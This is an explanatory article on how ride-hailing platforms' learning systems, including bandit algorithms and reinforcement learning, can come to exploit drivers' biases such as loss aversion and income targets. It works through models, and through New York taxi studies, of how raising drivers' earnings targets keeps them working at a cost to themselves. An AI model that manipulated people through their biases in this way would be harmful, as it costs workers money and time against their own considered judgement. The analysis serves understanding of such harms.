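# How Optimizing Systems Learn to Exploit the Behavioural Biases of the People They Manage

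## How a platform manages people it cannot give orders to

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash use phone apps to match customers with drivers and couriers, set the price of each job and keep a share of it. The workers supply their own vehicles and choose their own hours, so software does much of what a supervisor does elsewhere. It assigns jobs, sets pay, sends messages and records results, which researchers call algorithmic management. The software often tries many messages, bonuses and offers and keeps those that increase a measured quantity, such as hours worked. Even if nobody at the company intends it, this process can end up exploiting behavioural biases, which are regular departures from what people would choose if they were informed and had time to reflect.

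### Influence in place of a rota

A bus company can tell a driver to start at six on New Year's Eve. Uber told its drivers that they could set their own schedules, but its passengers still expect a car within minutes at any hour, so the company has to persuade enough drivers to be on the right streets. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, called this "soft control". They spent nine months reading drivers' online forums and interviewed seven drivers. Their sample may lean towards discontented drivers, but it documents well how the app worked.

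A driver decides many times a day whether to log on, accept a job, move to another district or go home, and the platform shapes most of what the driver knows at those moments. It writes the messages and chooses the defaults, meaning what happens if the driver does nothing. It also sets pay and bonuses, decides who gets which job offer, and discloses or withholds facts about the trip. Rosenblat and Stark found that in 2015 an Uber driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request and could see neither the destination nor the fare beforehand. Some drivers could opt in to a guaranteed hourly wage if they accepted 90 per cent of requests and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of every hour, conditions close to those of a shift. Much of this now reaches drivers through a single screen, the driver app's feed. Uber's *Introducing Carbon Feed for Earners* lists bonuses, promotions, "insights" and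 inbox messages among the feed's contents.

### The management loop

Software can record the effect of each of these levers and adjust them. Suppose a driver taps the button to log off at eight in the evening. The loop then has five steps.

1. The system observes the driver: where the car is, how long the driver has been online, how the driver responded to earlier offers.
2. It picks an action, perhaps a message about demand nearby, a bonus for three more trips, or nothing at all.
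3. It records the response. The driver leaves, or stays for another 70 minutes.
4. It computes a reward, a number that scores the outcome, such as extra minutes online minus the cost of any bonus.
5. It updates its estimate of how well that action works on such a driver at such a moment, and starts again.

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft's matching software learns in real time. The software assigns a driver to a passenger, then uses the result, such as a completed trip or its revenue, to improve later assignments. *Learning Personalized Utility Functions for Drivers in Ride-hailing Systems Using Ensemble Hypernetworks* (2025) models how individual drivers decide whether to accept a request. In one comparison of two drivers who faced identical pay, the model gave money more weight in the younger driver's decision.

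The reward in step four is a **proxy objective**: a measurable quantity that a system is tuned to raise, and that may differ from what its operator or users value. A school that judges teachers by exam marks has adopted one, since marks stand in for learning and a teacher can raise them by drilling past papers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning*, give a case from Uber, where staff used to divide the incentive budget among cities with spreadsheets and personal experience. The newer system predicts each week how drivers and riders will respond to different budgets, and then looks for the budgets $b$ that solve

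$$\max_{b} \sum_{c \in \text{cities}} obj_c(b_c)$$

while total spending stays within a fixed limit. The paper describes $obj$ only as "some objective of importance to the business". A driver's tiredness or regret can affect the answer only so far as it moves $obj$.

An **A/B test** assigns people at random to two versions of something and compares the results. A café could hand out two menus at random and compare the average bill. *Under the Hood of Uber's Experimentation Platform* (Zhou, Liu and Feng, 2018) reported that more than 1,000 experiments were running at any given time across Uber's apps, including the driver app. It mentions drivers' "supply hours" as something a team might want to measure. In a classic test, the split between versions stays fixed until the end, when someone decides from the results which version to keep.

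A **bandit algorithm** tries several options, records the reward from each and shifts towards those with the highest rewards, rather than keeping a fixed split. In Uber's example, a meal-delivery campaign tried ten email subject lines, and the reward was people opening the email. *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, 2025) explains the most popular method, Thompson sampling. For each option, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over how good that option might be. It draws one random value from each distribution and uses the option with the highest draw.

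Suppose 30 of 100 people opened an email with subject line A, and 20 of 100 opened one with line B. If the algorithm began by treating all open rates as equally likely, its distributions for the two rates now centre near 0.30 and 0.21. A draw for A beats a draw for B about 95 per cent of the time, so about 95 per cent of the next emails carry line A. The rest carry line B in case the early results were luck. A *contextual* bandit also takes the context into account. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes its reward as $R(s,a)$ instead of $R(a)$ because the best action $a$ can differ with the context $s$, as the best advert differs with the web page around it. If $s$ describes a person, the algorithm can learn that different people respond to different messages.

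**Reinforcement learning** trains a system by trial and reward to choose sequences of actions that maximise total reward. Someone who learns chess by playing faces the same problem, because giving up a pawn looks bad now and may look good ten moves later. In ride-hailing the later moves are later trips. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes software, in use in over 400 cities, that estimates a value $V(s)$ for a driver who is free at a given place and time $s$. After a trip that takes the driver from $s$ to $s'$, the software moves its estimate of $V(s)$ towards

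$$\gamma^{ETA}\, r + \gamma^{ETD}\, V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the trip, $ETA$ the time to the pickup, $ETD$ the time to the destination, and $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A trip into a district where drivers sit idle leads to a low $V(s')$, so it scores badly even if it pays well.

In Uber's experiments, this software raised driver earnings by 0.52 per cent and cut passengers' cancellations by 2.2 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a similar system in five cities raised driver income by about 1.3 per cent, though the smallest markets saw no gain or a slight loss. These effects are small but favour drivers. The loop does not inherently work against workers, and much depends on what the operator rewards.

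### Who pays for the waiting

Drivers and platforms both lose when cars are too scarce. Azagirre and colleagues describe a spiral in which drivers spend so long reaching distant passengers that even fewer cars are free for the next request. Once there are enough cars to avoid this, the platform still gains from adding more because passengers wait less, but each driver would rather have fewer rivals.

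The conflict comes from unpaid idle time. In the UK, Uber pays drivers for the drive to the pickup and for the trip, but not for the wait between jobs. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied 1.5 million trips by 258 UK Uber drivers. From 2020 to 2024, these drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's count of working time. If waiting is counted as work, they averaged £15.98, before fuel, insurance and repairs. In most months since 2023, they spent longer waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. The drivers, out of about 100,000 in the country, volunteered for the study and may have had more trouble with Uber than most.

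A platform has little reason to mind if extra drivers lower each driver's earnings. In a hypothetical town, passengers need 60 hours of paid driving between eight and nine in the evening, at £30 an hour. With 100 drivers online, the platform pays out £1,800, an average of £18 each. If messages and bonuses bring the number online to 120, passengers wait less and the platform still pays £1,800, plus the cost of the bonuses, while the average driver's pay falls to £15. Shorter waits might attract more passengers and restore some of the drivers' lost earnings, but the platform benefits either way.

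New York City's minimum-pay formula is meant to make Uber and Lyft pay for the time drivers spend waiting. It divides the basic rates by the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger aboard. If that share is half, a trip worth $20 at the basic rates must pay $40. The city expected the companies to respond by taking on fewer new drivers. According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), they kept recruiting, then raised the measured share by locking out drivers mid-shift. This is the regulator's account, and both companies opposed its rules. Still, the lockouts suggest that a platform wants drivers to stay online only when it doesn't have to pay for their waiting.

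### When influence becomes exploitation

A conflict of interest is common in any job, and most of the ways in which a platform gets its way involve no bias at all. A platform exploits a bias when three conditions hold together:

1. the operator's reward rises;
2. the change in the person's behaviour runs through a bias;
3. the person loses by their own standard, which means by what they would choose if informed and given time to reflect.

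Suppose a driver plans to stop at eight, but the platform sends a message that today's earnings are $10 short of a round figure. The driver works another hour, and the platform gains an hour of supply. If the driver stayed only because falling short of the round figure felt like a loss, a bias caused the extra hour. The third condition is also met if the driver, after thinking it over with the likely earnings in view, would have preferred to go home.

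Whether a message exploits a driver's biases depends on what it says. An extra $15 for the hour is higher pay, and it may keep the driver on the road simply because the hour is now worth working. A truthful notice that a nearby concert is about to end is useful information, while a false one would be deception, which can hurt even a driver who reasons perfectly well. Real messages can fall somewhere between truth and deception. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber often used identical language for demand it had measured and demand it had only predicted, and one driver complained of being told it was the biggest night of the year "when everything is dead".

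A platform's use of bargaining power is easy to mistake for exploitation of a bias, because the driver loses in both cases. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports city data from Chicago on more than 30,000 drivers whom ride-hailing platforms had removed from their apps. Fewer than 4 per cent regained access. A driver who takes a bad trip for fear of being removed has made no error of judgement, and neither has one who accepts an unprofitable trip because the app hid the destination. Remedies aimed at biases would not help either driver.

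Some influence works through a bias and leaves the person no worse off. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of organ-donor forms, where changing the default raises registrations because people tend to keep the default. The paper finds that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The three-part test keeps incentives and harm but drops intent, because a learning system can arrive at a harmful tactic that no person planned. It also drops covertness, because a driver may understand exactly how a message influences them and still keep driving.

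The third condition is the hard one to establish, because nobody observes the evening that the driver would have spent at home, and some drivers will be glad of the money. Defenders of the platforms also have their best argument here. Manne (2017) responded to a *New York Times* investigation of Uber's psychological techniques with *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*. The title's description is fair for any tactic that leaves drivers no worse off by their own standards, even if the tactic works through a bias. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence about what the drivers wanted, as well as evidence that a message changes their behaviour.

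### Designed, selected or learned

Exploitation by design starts with a person who knows about a bias and builds something to use it. The *Times* investigation suggested that Uber had this kind of knowledge. According to Shen's (2017) summary, *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers*, the company employed hundreds of social and data scientists who tried out video game techniques and other methods to influence drivers without the drivers noticing much.

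A team can exploit a bias without knowing any psychology. It might write twenty messages, test them all and keep the one that adds the most working hours. If that message relies on a bias, the team may never find out, because the test shows only that the message won. This becomes more likely as a company tests more variants, and companies test a great many. GrowthBook's *How DoorDash runs 12,000 experiments per year across a 3-sided marketplace* gives the annual total for one delivery company.

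In learned exploitation, the system learns which action to take with which person, and no one reviews the individual choices. In a job advertisement, *Staff Software Engineer*, Uber asks for behavioural models that capture how riders and drivers respond to the platform's decisions, so that the software can allow for those responses when it optimises. Such models are sensible for a dispatcher to have, but they will also capture biased responses along with considered ones, and they can work without distinguishing the two.

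These routes can overlap. In Uber's email campaign, people wrote the ten subject lines and an algorithm chose among them without a human judge. The route matters mostly because it determines what evidence remains. Designers leave memos and specifications, while an A/B test leaves data that an analyst can later search for effects on anything the company recorded, including how long couriers worked without a break. Bandit algorithms make this kind of analysis more difficult. Huang and Weinstein list among the difficulties of using them at DoorDash that it is much harder to draw conclusions about any quantity outside the reward. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for a system's safety even when it behaves in ways they did not foresee.

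Social media feeds and chatbots can run the same loop with a different reward, usually time spent or return visits, which the industry calls engagement. The action is then the next video or reply. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series because they will feel they must finish it once they have spent hours on it. Nobody pays these users for the extra hour, so they mostly lose time. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts it as a harm when a platform's design keeps people there after they want to leave, even if they lose little on any one evening, because the losses add up over the years.

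## How an earnings target changes the decision to stop work

A driver who works another hour because the day's earnings are $10 short of a round figure departs from the standard economic model of work. In that model, which Crawford (2015) explains in *Reference-dependence and loss aversion II*, workers trade leisure for income at a given wage. A driver goes home once the next hour's pay is no longer worth the effort. One good day barely changes what a person earns over a lifetime, so an extra dollar is worth as much after a good morning as after a bad one. Drivers should therefore work longer on days when each hour pays more.

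Suppose that a driver who has been at the wheel for $h$ hours would, after thinking it over, accept no less than $4h$ dollars an hour for the effort of driving further. This minimum is 24 dollars an hour after six hours and 40 after ten, and it adds up to $2H^2$ dollars over a day of $H$ hours. A driver who earns $w$ dollars an hour stops when $4h = w$, after $w/4$ hours.

The driver therefore works 6 hours at $24 an hour, 7.5 hours at $30 and 10 hours at $40. Economists measure this response with the **wage elasticity of hours**, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by one per cent. This driver's elasticity is 1.

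### Adding a reference point

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a **reference point**, and that losses weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called **loss aversion**. A driver's reference point might be a day's expected earnings, so that falling short counts as a loss. **Income targeting** means working until the day's earnings reach such a goal, then becoming much more willing to stop.

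Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, write this as a formula. In slightly simplified form, a driver with income $I$, hours $H$ and target $T$ has the utility

$$U = (1-\eta)\,I + \eta\,n(I) - C(H)$$

$$n(I) = \begin{cases} I - T & \text{if } I \ge T \\ \lambda\,(I - T) & \text{if } I < T \end{cases}$$

Here $C(H)$ is the cost of effort, and $n(I)$ is the feeling of gain or loss. $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much that feeling matters compared with the money, and $\lambda$ sets how much more a loss weighs than a gain. Each dollar above the target adds 1 to utility, while each dollar below it adds $1-\eta+\eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ is one half and $\lambda$ is 3, a dollar below the target adds 2. Other pairs of values also give 2, so we can infer only the combined figure from when a driver stops. Thakral and Tô estimated this figure at about 2 for New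 York taxi drivers when they assumed a target that stays fixed all day.

Suppose the driver now has a target of $240, and each dollar feels like $2 below the target and $1 above it. At $24 an hour, reaching the target takes 10 hours. Until then, an hour's pay feels like $48 and effort costs at most $40 an hour, so the driver keeps working. Past the target, an hour's pay feels like only $24, which is less than the effort costs, so the driver stops. At $30 an hour, the driver reaches the target and stops after 8 hours. At $40 an hour, the driver reaches the target after 6 hours, but effort then costs only $24 an hour, so the driver keeps working for 10 hours in total.

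| Pay per hour | Hours without a target | Hours with a $240 target | Earnings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 | 10 | $200 |
| $24 | 6 | 10 | $240 |
| $30 | 7.5 | 8 | $240 |
| $40 | 10 | 10 | $400 |

The range of pay in which hours fall follows from the same comparison. The driver reaches the target after $240/w$ hours, when effort costs $4 \times 240/w$, or $960/w$, dollars an hour. The driver stops exactly there if that cost is more than an hour's pay at its ordinary value but less than an hour's pay at double value:

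$$w < \frac{960}{w} < 2w$$

So $w^2$ must lie between 480 and 960, and $w$ between about 21.9 and 31.0.

When pay is between about $22 and $31 an hour, the driver works fewer hours as pay rises. The driver stops at $240 throughout this range, so a one per cent rise in pay cuts hours by about one per cent, which is a wage elasticity of hours of −1. Below $22 the driver stops before reaching the target, and above $31 the driver continues past it. In both of those ranges, hours rise with pay.

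### What the target costs the driver

On the $24 day, the driver earns at least as much as the effort is worth in each of the first 6 hours. The driver then works 4 more hours to reach the target, earning $96 for effort worth $128, so the target costs the driver $32. On the $30 day, the same target costs the driver only 50 cents. The driver works half an hour longer than is optimal in the standard model, earning $15 for effort worth $15.50.

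The driver also spreads work badly across days. Working 10 hours on a day that pays $24 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays $30 an hour brings in $480. Working 8 hours on the slow day and 10 on the busy one would bring in $492 for the same 18 hours.

If an earnings target never changed, a lasting rise in pay could make people work less, which Crawford notes few economists believe. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, avoid this problem by using a person's recent expectations as the reference point. A driver who expects $24 an hour, and plans a sensible day around it, aims for $144 and stops after 6 hours, while one who expects $30 aims for $225 and stops after 7.5. Hours rise with pay, as in the standard model, as long as the day goes as expected.

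The bias returns when pay differs from what the driver expected. If the driver expected $30 an hour but earns $24, reaching the $225 target takes almost 9.4 hours, and the driver works all of them. Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, use this distinction between expected and unexpected pay to explain how drivers could respond normally to a predictable pay rise and still go home early after an unusually good morning.

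A bad expectation can also fulfil itself. On a day that pays $24 an hour, a driver who expects to make $240 will work 10 hours, while one who expects $144 will stop after 6. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory assumes that people choose the self-fulfilling plan that is best for them. A platform that influences what drivers expect to earn could push them towards a worse plan.

### Why a platform would move the target

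A fixed target suits a platform badly. The driver works 10 hours on the $24 day, when passengers are probably scarce and an extra car mostly takes trips from other drivers, but stops 2 hours earlier on the $30 day, when passengers are more likely to be waiting. A platform that understood this pattern would want to raise the target on busy days.

Suppose the platform sends a message setting a goal of $270 on a day when the driver earns $30 an hour. The driver works a ninth hour to reach it, earning $30 for effort that the driver values at $34. If the platform keeps 25 per cent of fares, passengers paid $40 for that hour's trips and the platform gains $10, provided that nobody else would have served them. The driver works the extra hour only because the goal has changed, since hourly pay is the same and the driver has learned nothing new about demand.

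The platform could have paid for the extra hour openly with a $5 bonus. That would have raised the driver's pay to $35, enough to cover the effort, and left the platform with a $5 gain. Raising the target instead saves the platform the bonus and leaves the driver $4 worse off. In the model, this works up to a target of $450 and a 15-hour day. At that point effort costs $60 an hour, and the driver's pay no longer covers it even when each dollar counts double. Real drivers would surely stop taking the target seriously well before then.

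Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested in a laboratory whether changing only people's expectations changes how much they work. They asked 500 people how many rows of blurry Greek text they would copy under each of two offers. Both offers gave an even chance of earning either 20 cents a row or a fixed sum, regardless of how many rows they copied. The fixed sum was likely to be $0 under one offer and $20 under the other.

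Under the standard model, people should copy the same number of rows with either offer, because the reward for each additional row is the same. If expectations set the reference point, loss-averse people should copy more when they expect more money. The researchers had measured each person's loss aversion beforehand, and more loss-averse people did tend to respond more strongly to the higher expectation. A second experiment, in which 1,024 people could exchange goods, also linked the size of the response to loss aversion. Neither experiment fits the theory perfectly, and the researchers think other influences, such as habit or limited attention, may also affect people's choices. Copying Greek in a laboratory is also very different from driving for an evening.

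### Whether the feelings count

The $32 and $4 losses are based on the assumption that a dollar is always worth a dollar to the driver, and that the feeling of falling short is a mistake that shouldn't be counted. Economists disagree about this. Crawford argues that reference dependence is "not irrational per se", since people can pursue gains and avoid losses as consistently as they pursue income. On his view, the 4 extra hours on the $24 day can be worthwhile, because they brought in $96 that felt like $192, for effort worth $128.

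Both views predict the same hours, so records of when drivers log off cannot show whether the disappointment of missing a target should count. Disappointment is unpleasant, and a driver who goes home $96 short may have a worse evening for it. But the target is often arbitrary, and a driver looking back over the month might well prefer the extra $12 from swapping hours between days. Under the three-part test for exploitation, the answer depends on each driver's considered judgement, and drivers may differ.

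The dispute over whether the feeling is a bias or counts toward welfare matters less when a platform raises the target. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, show that in simple models of loss aversion, a higher reference point leaves people worse off on either view. If the feeling is a bias, working the ninth hour on the $30 day leaves the driver $4 worse off. The driver loses more if the feeling counts, because the extra $30 only brings earnings up to the new target and so gives no sense of gain. With $\eta$ at one half, the money alone adds 15 dollars of welfare, against 34 dollars of effort.

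That result can fail if the driver has a second target. Crawford and Meng's model includes a target for hours, so working longer than planned also feels like a loss. Suppose a driver has targets of $240 and 6 hours, and effort past the sixth hour counts double. On a day that pays $40 an hour, the driver reaches both targets after 6 hours and goes home, but would work 10 hours without the targets. If a message raises the income target to $280, the driver stays for a seventh hour and earns $40 for effort worth $26. Someone who regards both targets as biases should welcome the message. A platform could fairly use this argument for drivers who tend to stop too soon, but it would need to know which drivers those are.

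Reck and Seibold apply their analysis to retirement in Germany, where many people stop work at exactly the official "normal" age. They estimate that raising that age by a year would improve welfare, partly because workers would no longer see the extra year of work as lost leisure. Moving a reference point can therefore help people, depending on which way their biases already push them.

### How strong loss aversion is

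Most estimates of loss aversion come from gambles. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) gives the typical finding that an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15 often feels like a bad bet. Someone who would risk at most $10 for the same chance to win $20 weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and estimated an average ratio of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The value of 2 in the driver's example is therefore close to the average, but it is higher than a typical estimate because a few very large ones pull the average up. In the 2021 working-paper version, the median was 1.69, and about 94 per cent of estimates were above 1. Many economists still use an older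 figure of 2.25, which came from 25 graduate students choosing between hypothetical lotteries.

Critics argue that the design of the gambles produces much of the measured loss aversion. Many experiments offer gains that are larger than the losses, or list the bets in order of size. If gains run up to $40 and losses only to $20, a $20 loss is the worst outcome on the list, while a $20 gain looks middling. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) describes a 2025 reanalysis of the Brown data by Yechiam and Zeif that included only gambles with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order. The loss-aversion ratio fell to 1.07, which was not statistically distinguishable from no loss aversion. An earlier meta-analysis by Walasek and colleagues, using raw data from 17 articles, found a ratio of 1.31.

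Loss aversion may also depend on the size of the stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports five studies with 2,001 participants that found no loss aversion for small amounts when gains and losses were symmetrical and in random order. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, concludes that loss aversion is not a general principle but a conditional effect that appears mostly when the stakes are material. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* disputes this, reporting experiments that found significant loss aversion for both small and large stakes, but with ratios of only 1.25 to 1.45. A driver choosing whether to work one more hour has perhaps $30 at stake, so the findings for small stakes are the relevant ones.

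The results in the driver's example depend heavily on these numbers. With a ratio of 1.31 instead of 2, higher pay reduces hours only between about $27 and $31. On the $24 day, the driver stops work shortly before the eighth hour, and the bias costs about $7 instead of $32. With a ratio of 1.07, the bias costs 35 cents on that day.

The effect of raising the target on the $30 day depends less on the exact loss-aversion ratio. By the end of the ninth hour, effort costs $36 an hour, so any ratio above 1.2 is enough to keep the driver working until then. Even the modest loss aversion in the stake-size experiments would be enough, although a ratio of 1.07 would not. If the critics are only partly right, platforms could not use targets to get drivers to work very long days, but they could still get an extra hour from a driver who was about to stop.

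An average also hides differences between people. Campos-Mercade and colleagues classed about three quarters of their participants as loss-averse and one quarter as gain-seeking, who gave gains more weight than losses. They cite other research that found gain-seeking behaviour in up to 59 per cent of the general population. In theory, a higher expectation should make gain-seeking people work less. The effect did reverse for them in one of the two experiments, but it was only weaker in the other. A platform that raised every driver's target by the same amount might therefore lead some of them to stop work sooner.

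## What taxi and ride-hailing records show about income targets

If drivers work to an income target, their hours should fall by about one per cent for every one per cent rise in pay, at least on days when pay is close to what they expected. Economists have looked for this pattern mostly among New York taxi drivers. Many of these drivers lease a cab for a fixed fee, usually for 12 hours, and can go home early. They keep all the fares from each extra hour they work, less the cost of fuel, so they face much the same choice as the driver in the model.

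Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler (1997) started the dispute over income targets with *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*. They collected records of 1,826 shifts from drivers' handwritten trip sheets, divided each shift's fares by its length to get hourly earnings, and compared these with hours worked. Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014) reports that the 1997 paper's simplest estimates of the wage elasticity lay between −0.19 and −0.62. For inexperienced drivers, the estimates averaged about −1. Drivers seemed to go home early on good days and work late on bad ones. Some researchers used this result to argue that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers get fares quickly, reach their targets and leave.

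### Why dividing income by hours can mislead

Suppose a driver earns $240 in 8 hours, or $30 an hour. If the trip sheet mistakenly records 7.5 hours, the day appears to pay $32 an hour, and if it records 8.5, about $28. Such errors make shorter days look better paid, which economists call division bias. An error in hours changes calculated hourly earnings by the same percentage in the opposite direction, so errors alone would produce an elasticity of −1, the same figure that an income target predicts.

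Camerer and colleagues knew about this problem, so they predicted each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers earned on the same date, since an error on one driver's sheet cannot change what the others earned. The elasticity was then close to zero in their smallest sample, but between −0.93 and −1.31 in the two larger ones.

Those two samples cover only three days in 1988 and eight days in 1990, so anything unusual about a single date could distort the result. For example, many drivers may want to be home for dinner on the eve of a holiday. With fewer cabs about, the remaining drivers find passengers faster. Short hours then coincide with high hourly pay, even if nobody has an income target. Thakral and Tô explain that using other drivers' earnings doesn't remove such influences, because they affect everyone working that day.

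Treating a day as if it had one wage is also a problem, because the standard model's prediction depends on how earnings in one hour relate to earnings in the next. In *Is tomorrow another day?* (2005), Farber analysed a new set of trip sheets and found that one hour's earnings gave little indication of the next hour's. In that case, a driver who has had a good morning has more money but no better prospects for the afternoon, so the standard model predicts almost no change in hours. Camerer and colleagues had found that good hours tended to follow good hours, in which case the model predicts a longer day. Crawford and Meng point out that the model could explain strongly negative elasticities only if good hours were followed by bad ones to an implausible degree.

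### The chance of stopping after each trip

Farber therefore stopped using a daily wage and modelled a decision that drivers make over and over. At the end of each trip, a driver either goes home or looks for another passenger. In its simplest form, the model is

$$\Pr(\text{stop}) = \alpha h + \beta y + \text{controls}$$

where $h$ is the hours worked so far, $y$ is the money earned so far, and the controls allow for the time, the place, the weather and the individual driver. If drivers have income targets, $\beta$ should be positive: of two drivers who have worked equally long, the one with more money should be more likely to stop. In the standard model $\beta$ should be about zero.

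Farber found that hours worked had a large effect on when drivers stopped, and income had very little. An extra $100 raised the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5, so the true effect could easily have been zero. But Farber had only 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers. Thakral and Tô convert his estimate to a common scale, on which 10 per cent more income raises the chance of stopping by 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.0 to 4.4 per cent. That interval includes both zero and the effect they later found in millions of shifts.

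Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, tried to estimate drivers' income targets. Drivers were substantially more likely to stop when they reached their estimated target. But a driver's target seemed to vary so much from day to day that it was little help in predicting when that driver would stop, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

Crawford and Meng used the same trip sheets and argued that the problem was how the targets had been estimated. Drivers in the sample earned more from Thursday to Sunday than on other days, so a sensible driver would expect less on a Monday than on a Friday. Crawford and Meng therefore set each driver's income and hours targets at the driver's averages on previous shifts on the same weekday. They then separated the shifts by whether the first hour's earnings were above or below expectations.

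In the standard model this split should make almost no difference, but a driver with two targets will tend to reach the income target first after a good start and the hours target first after a bad one. After a good start, an extra hour of work raised the chance of stopping by 2.8 percentage points, while income had no statistically significant effect. After a bad start, an extra $100 of income raised the chance of stopping by 3.7 points, while hours had no statistically significant effect. Crawford and Meng concluded that drivers tended to stop at whichever target they reached second.

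The evidence about income is weaker than this reversal suggests. After a good start, an extra $100 raised the chance of stopping by 3.5 percentage points, almost the same as after a bad start, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The effect of hours changed more clearly, falling from 2.8 points to 0.5. It would have been hard to establish much more with data on 21 drivers.

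### Five years of every taxi trip

New York then required taxis to carry electronic devices that record every fare, time and location. Farber obtained records of every trip from 2009 to 2013, about 180 million a year, and studied a random sample of 8,802 drivers who together worked about 5 million shifts.

When Farber calculated hourly earnings by dividing each driver's income by hours, as in the original study, the elasticity was −0.10. When he instead predicted hourly earnings from those of a separate group of drivers on the same day, it was +0.59. Division bias would produce this change of sign. The elasticity was 0.37 on day shifts and 0.63 on night shifts, perhaps because many day drivers have to hand over their cab in the late afternoon and cannot easily stay out when business is good. Unusual dates could still affect these estimates, but less across five years than across three or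 eight days.

Farber also tested the version of the theory in which drivers' expectations set the target, so that only unexpected changes in pay can produce income targeting. Only about an eighth of the variation in average hourly earnings was unexpected. The rest could be predicted from the time of day, the calendar and changes in the official fare. Most changes in a driver's pay should therefore not produce income targeting, even if the driver is loss-averse.

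Unexpected changes in hourly pay gave a sharper test. In Farber's version of the model, if a loss weighs 1.5 times as much as a gain and a driver's elasticity of hours worked with respect to hourly pay would be 0.5 without a target, the driver should stop exactly at the target whenever hourly pay is between about 14 per cent below and 13 per cent above what the driver expected. About 98 per cent of days fell within that range, so the elasticity should have been close to −1 on almost all days. It was +0.38 even on the half of days when pay was closest to expectations, and +0.58 on the rest. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that most drivers have a fixed daily target.

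Income targets don't explain the shortage of taxis in the rain either. In rainy hours, drivers had a passenger in the cab about 4.8 per cent more of the time, but traffic was slower and they covered 2.4 per cent fewer miles with passengers aboard, so their hourly earnings did not change. Drivers could not have been reaching their targets sooner, yet the number of cabs on the street still fell by about 7 per cent. Farber suggests that some drivers dislike driving in the rain.

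Some drivers could still be income targeters even if the average driver is not. Farber estimated a separate elasticity for each of about 2,500 drivers who had worked at least 750 day or 750 night shifts. It was negative for about 25 per cent of the day drivers and 11 per cent of the night drivers. According to Thakral and Tô, the shares were about a third and a seventh in the version published in 2015.

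Only about 2 per cent of day drivers had an elasticity below −0.25, and about one in a thousand had one below −0.5, so this result does not show that a third of them work to a target. Errors in the individual estimates also widen their spread, so some drivers have a negative estimate when their true elasticity is not negative. However, Farber cites a smaller study by Kirk Doran in which about half of 66 taxi drivers became more likely to stop after an unexpected gain in income. Drivers clearly differ, but the two studies suggest very different proportions who respond to income in this way.

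### What drivers learn

Income targeting costs drivers money, so they have a reason to stop. Farber tested whether they do by following 17,076 drivers who did not appear in the 2009 records and started driving later. Their elasticity was not negative on average even in the first week, and it rose from about 0.3 in the second week to 0.6 after six months and 0.7 in the third year.

Most of the rise in elasticity with experience seems to come from learning, since Farber found the same rise among drivers who stayed for more than 28 shifts. Some of it could also come from drivers leaving, if those who respond poorly to changes in pay earn less and quit. Drivers who quit within 12 shifts had an elasticity of only 0.08 during that time, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 over the first 12 shifts of drivers who lasted longer.

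Michael Sheldon, an economist at Uber, similarly reported in 2016 that a substantial minority of the company's new drivers behaved like strict income targeters when they started, but stopped as they gained experience. If experience always had this effect, a platform could exploit the bias only in new drivers.

### Recent earnings and earlier earnings

Thakral and Tô found a different pattern by looking at when in a shift drivers earned their money. They started with all New York taxi trips in 2013 and removed faulty records, which left 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers. A typical shift had 22 trips and brought in about $270.

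Thakral and Tô first had to deal with a weakness in the earlier stopping models. Income and hours rise together during a shift, so if a model describes the effect of tiredness slightly wrongly, part of that effect can show up as an effect of income. When they simulated drivers who stop after a set number of hours regardless of income, the earlier models sometimes still produced an income effect, either positive or negative.

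Their own method compares only trips that end at nearly the same point in a shift. The estimate at 8.5 hours uses the 2.3 million trips that ended within ten minutes of that point, and it allows each driver a different tendency to stop there. About 13.2 per cent of these trips were the last of the shift. An extra 10 per cent of income, or $26, raised the chance of stopping by about 3 per cent, from 13.2 to 13.6 per cent.

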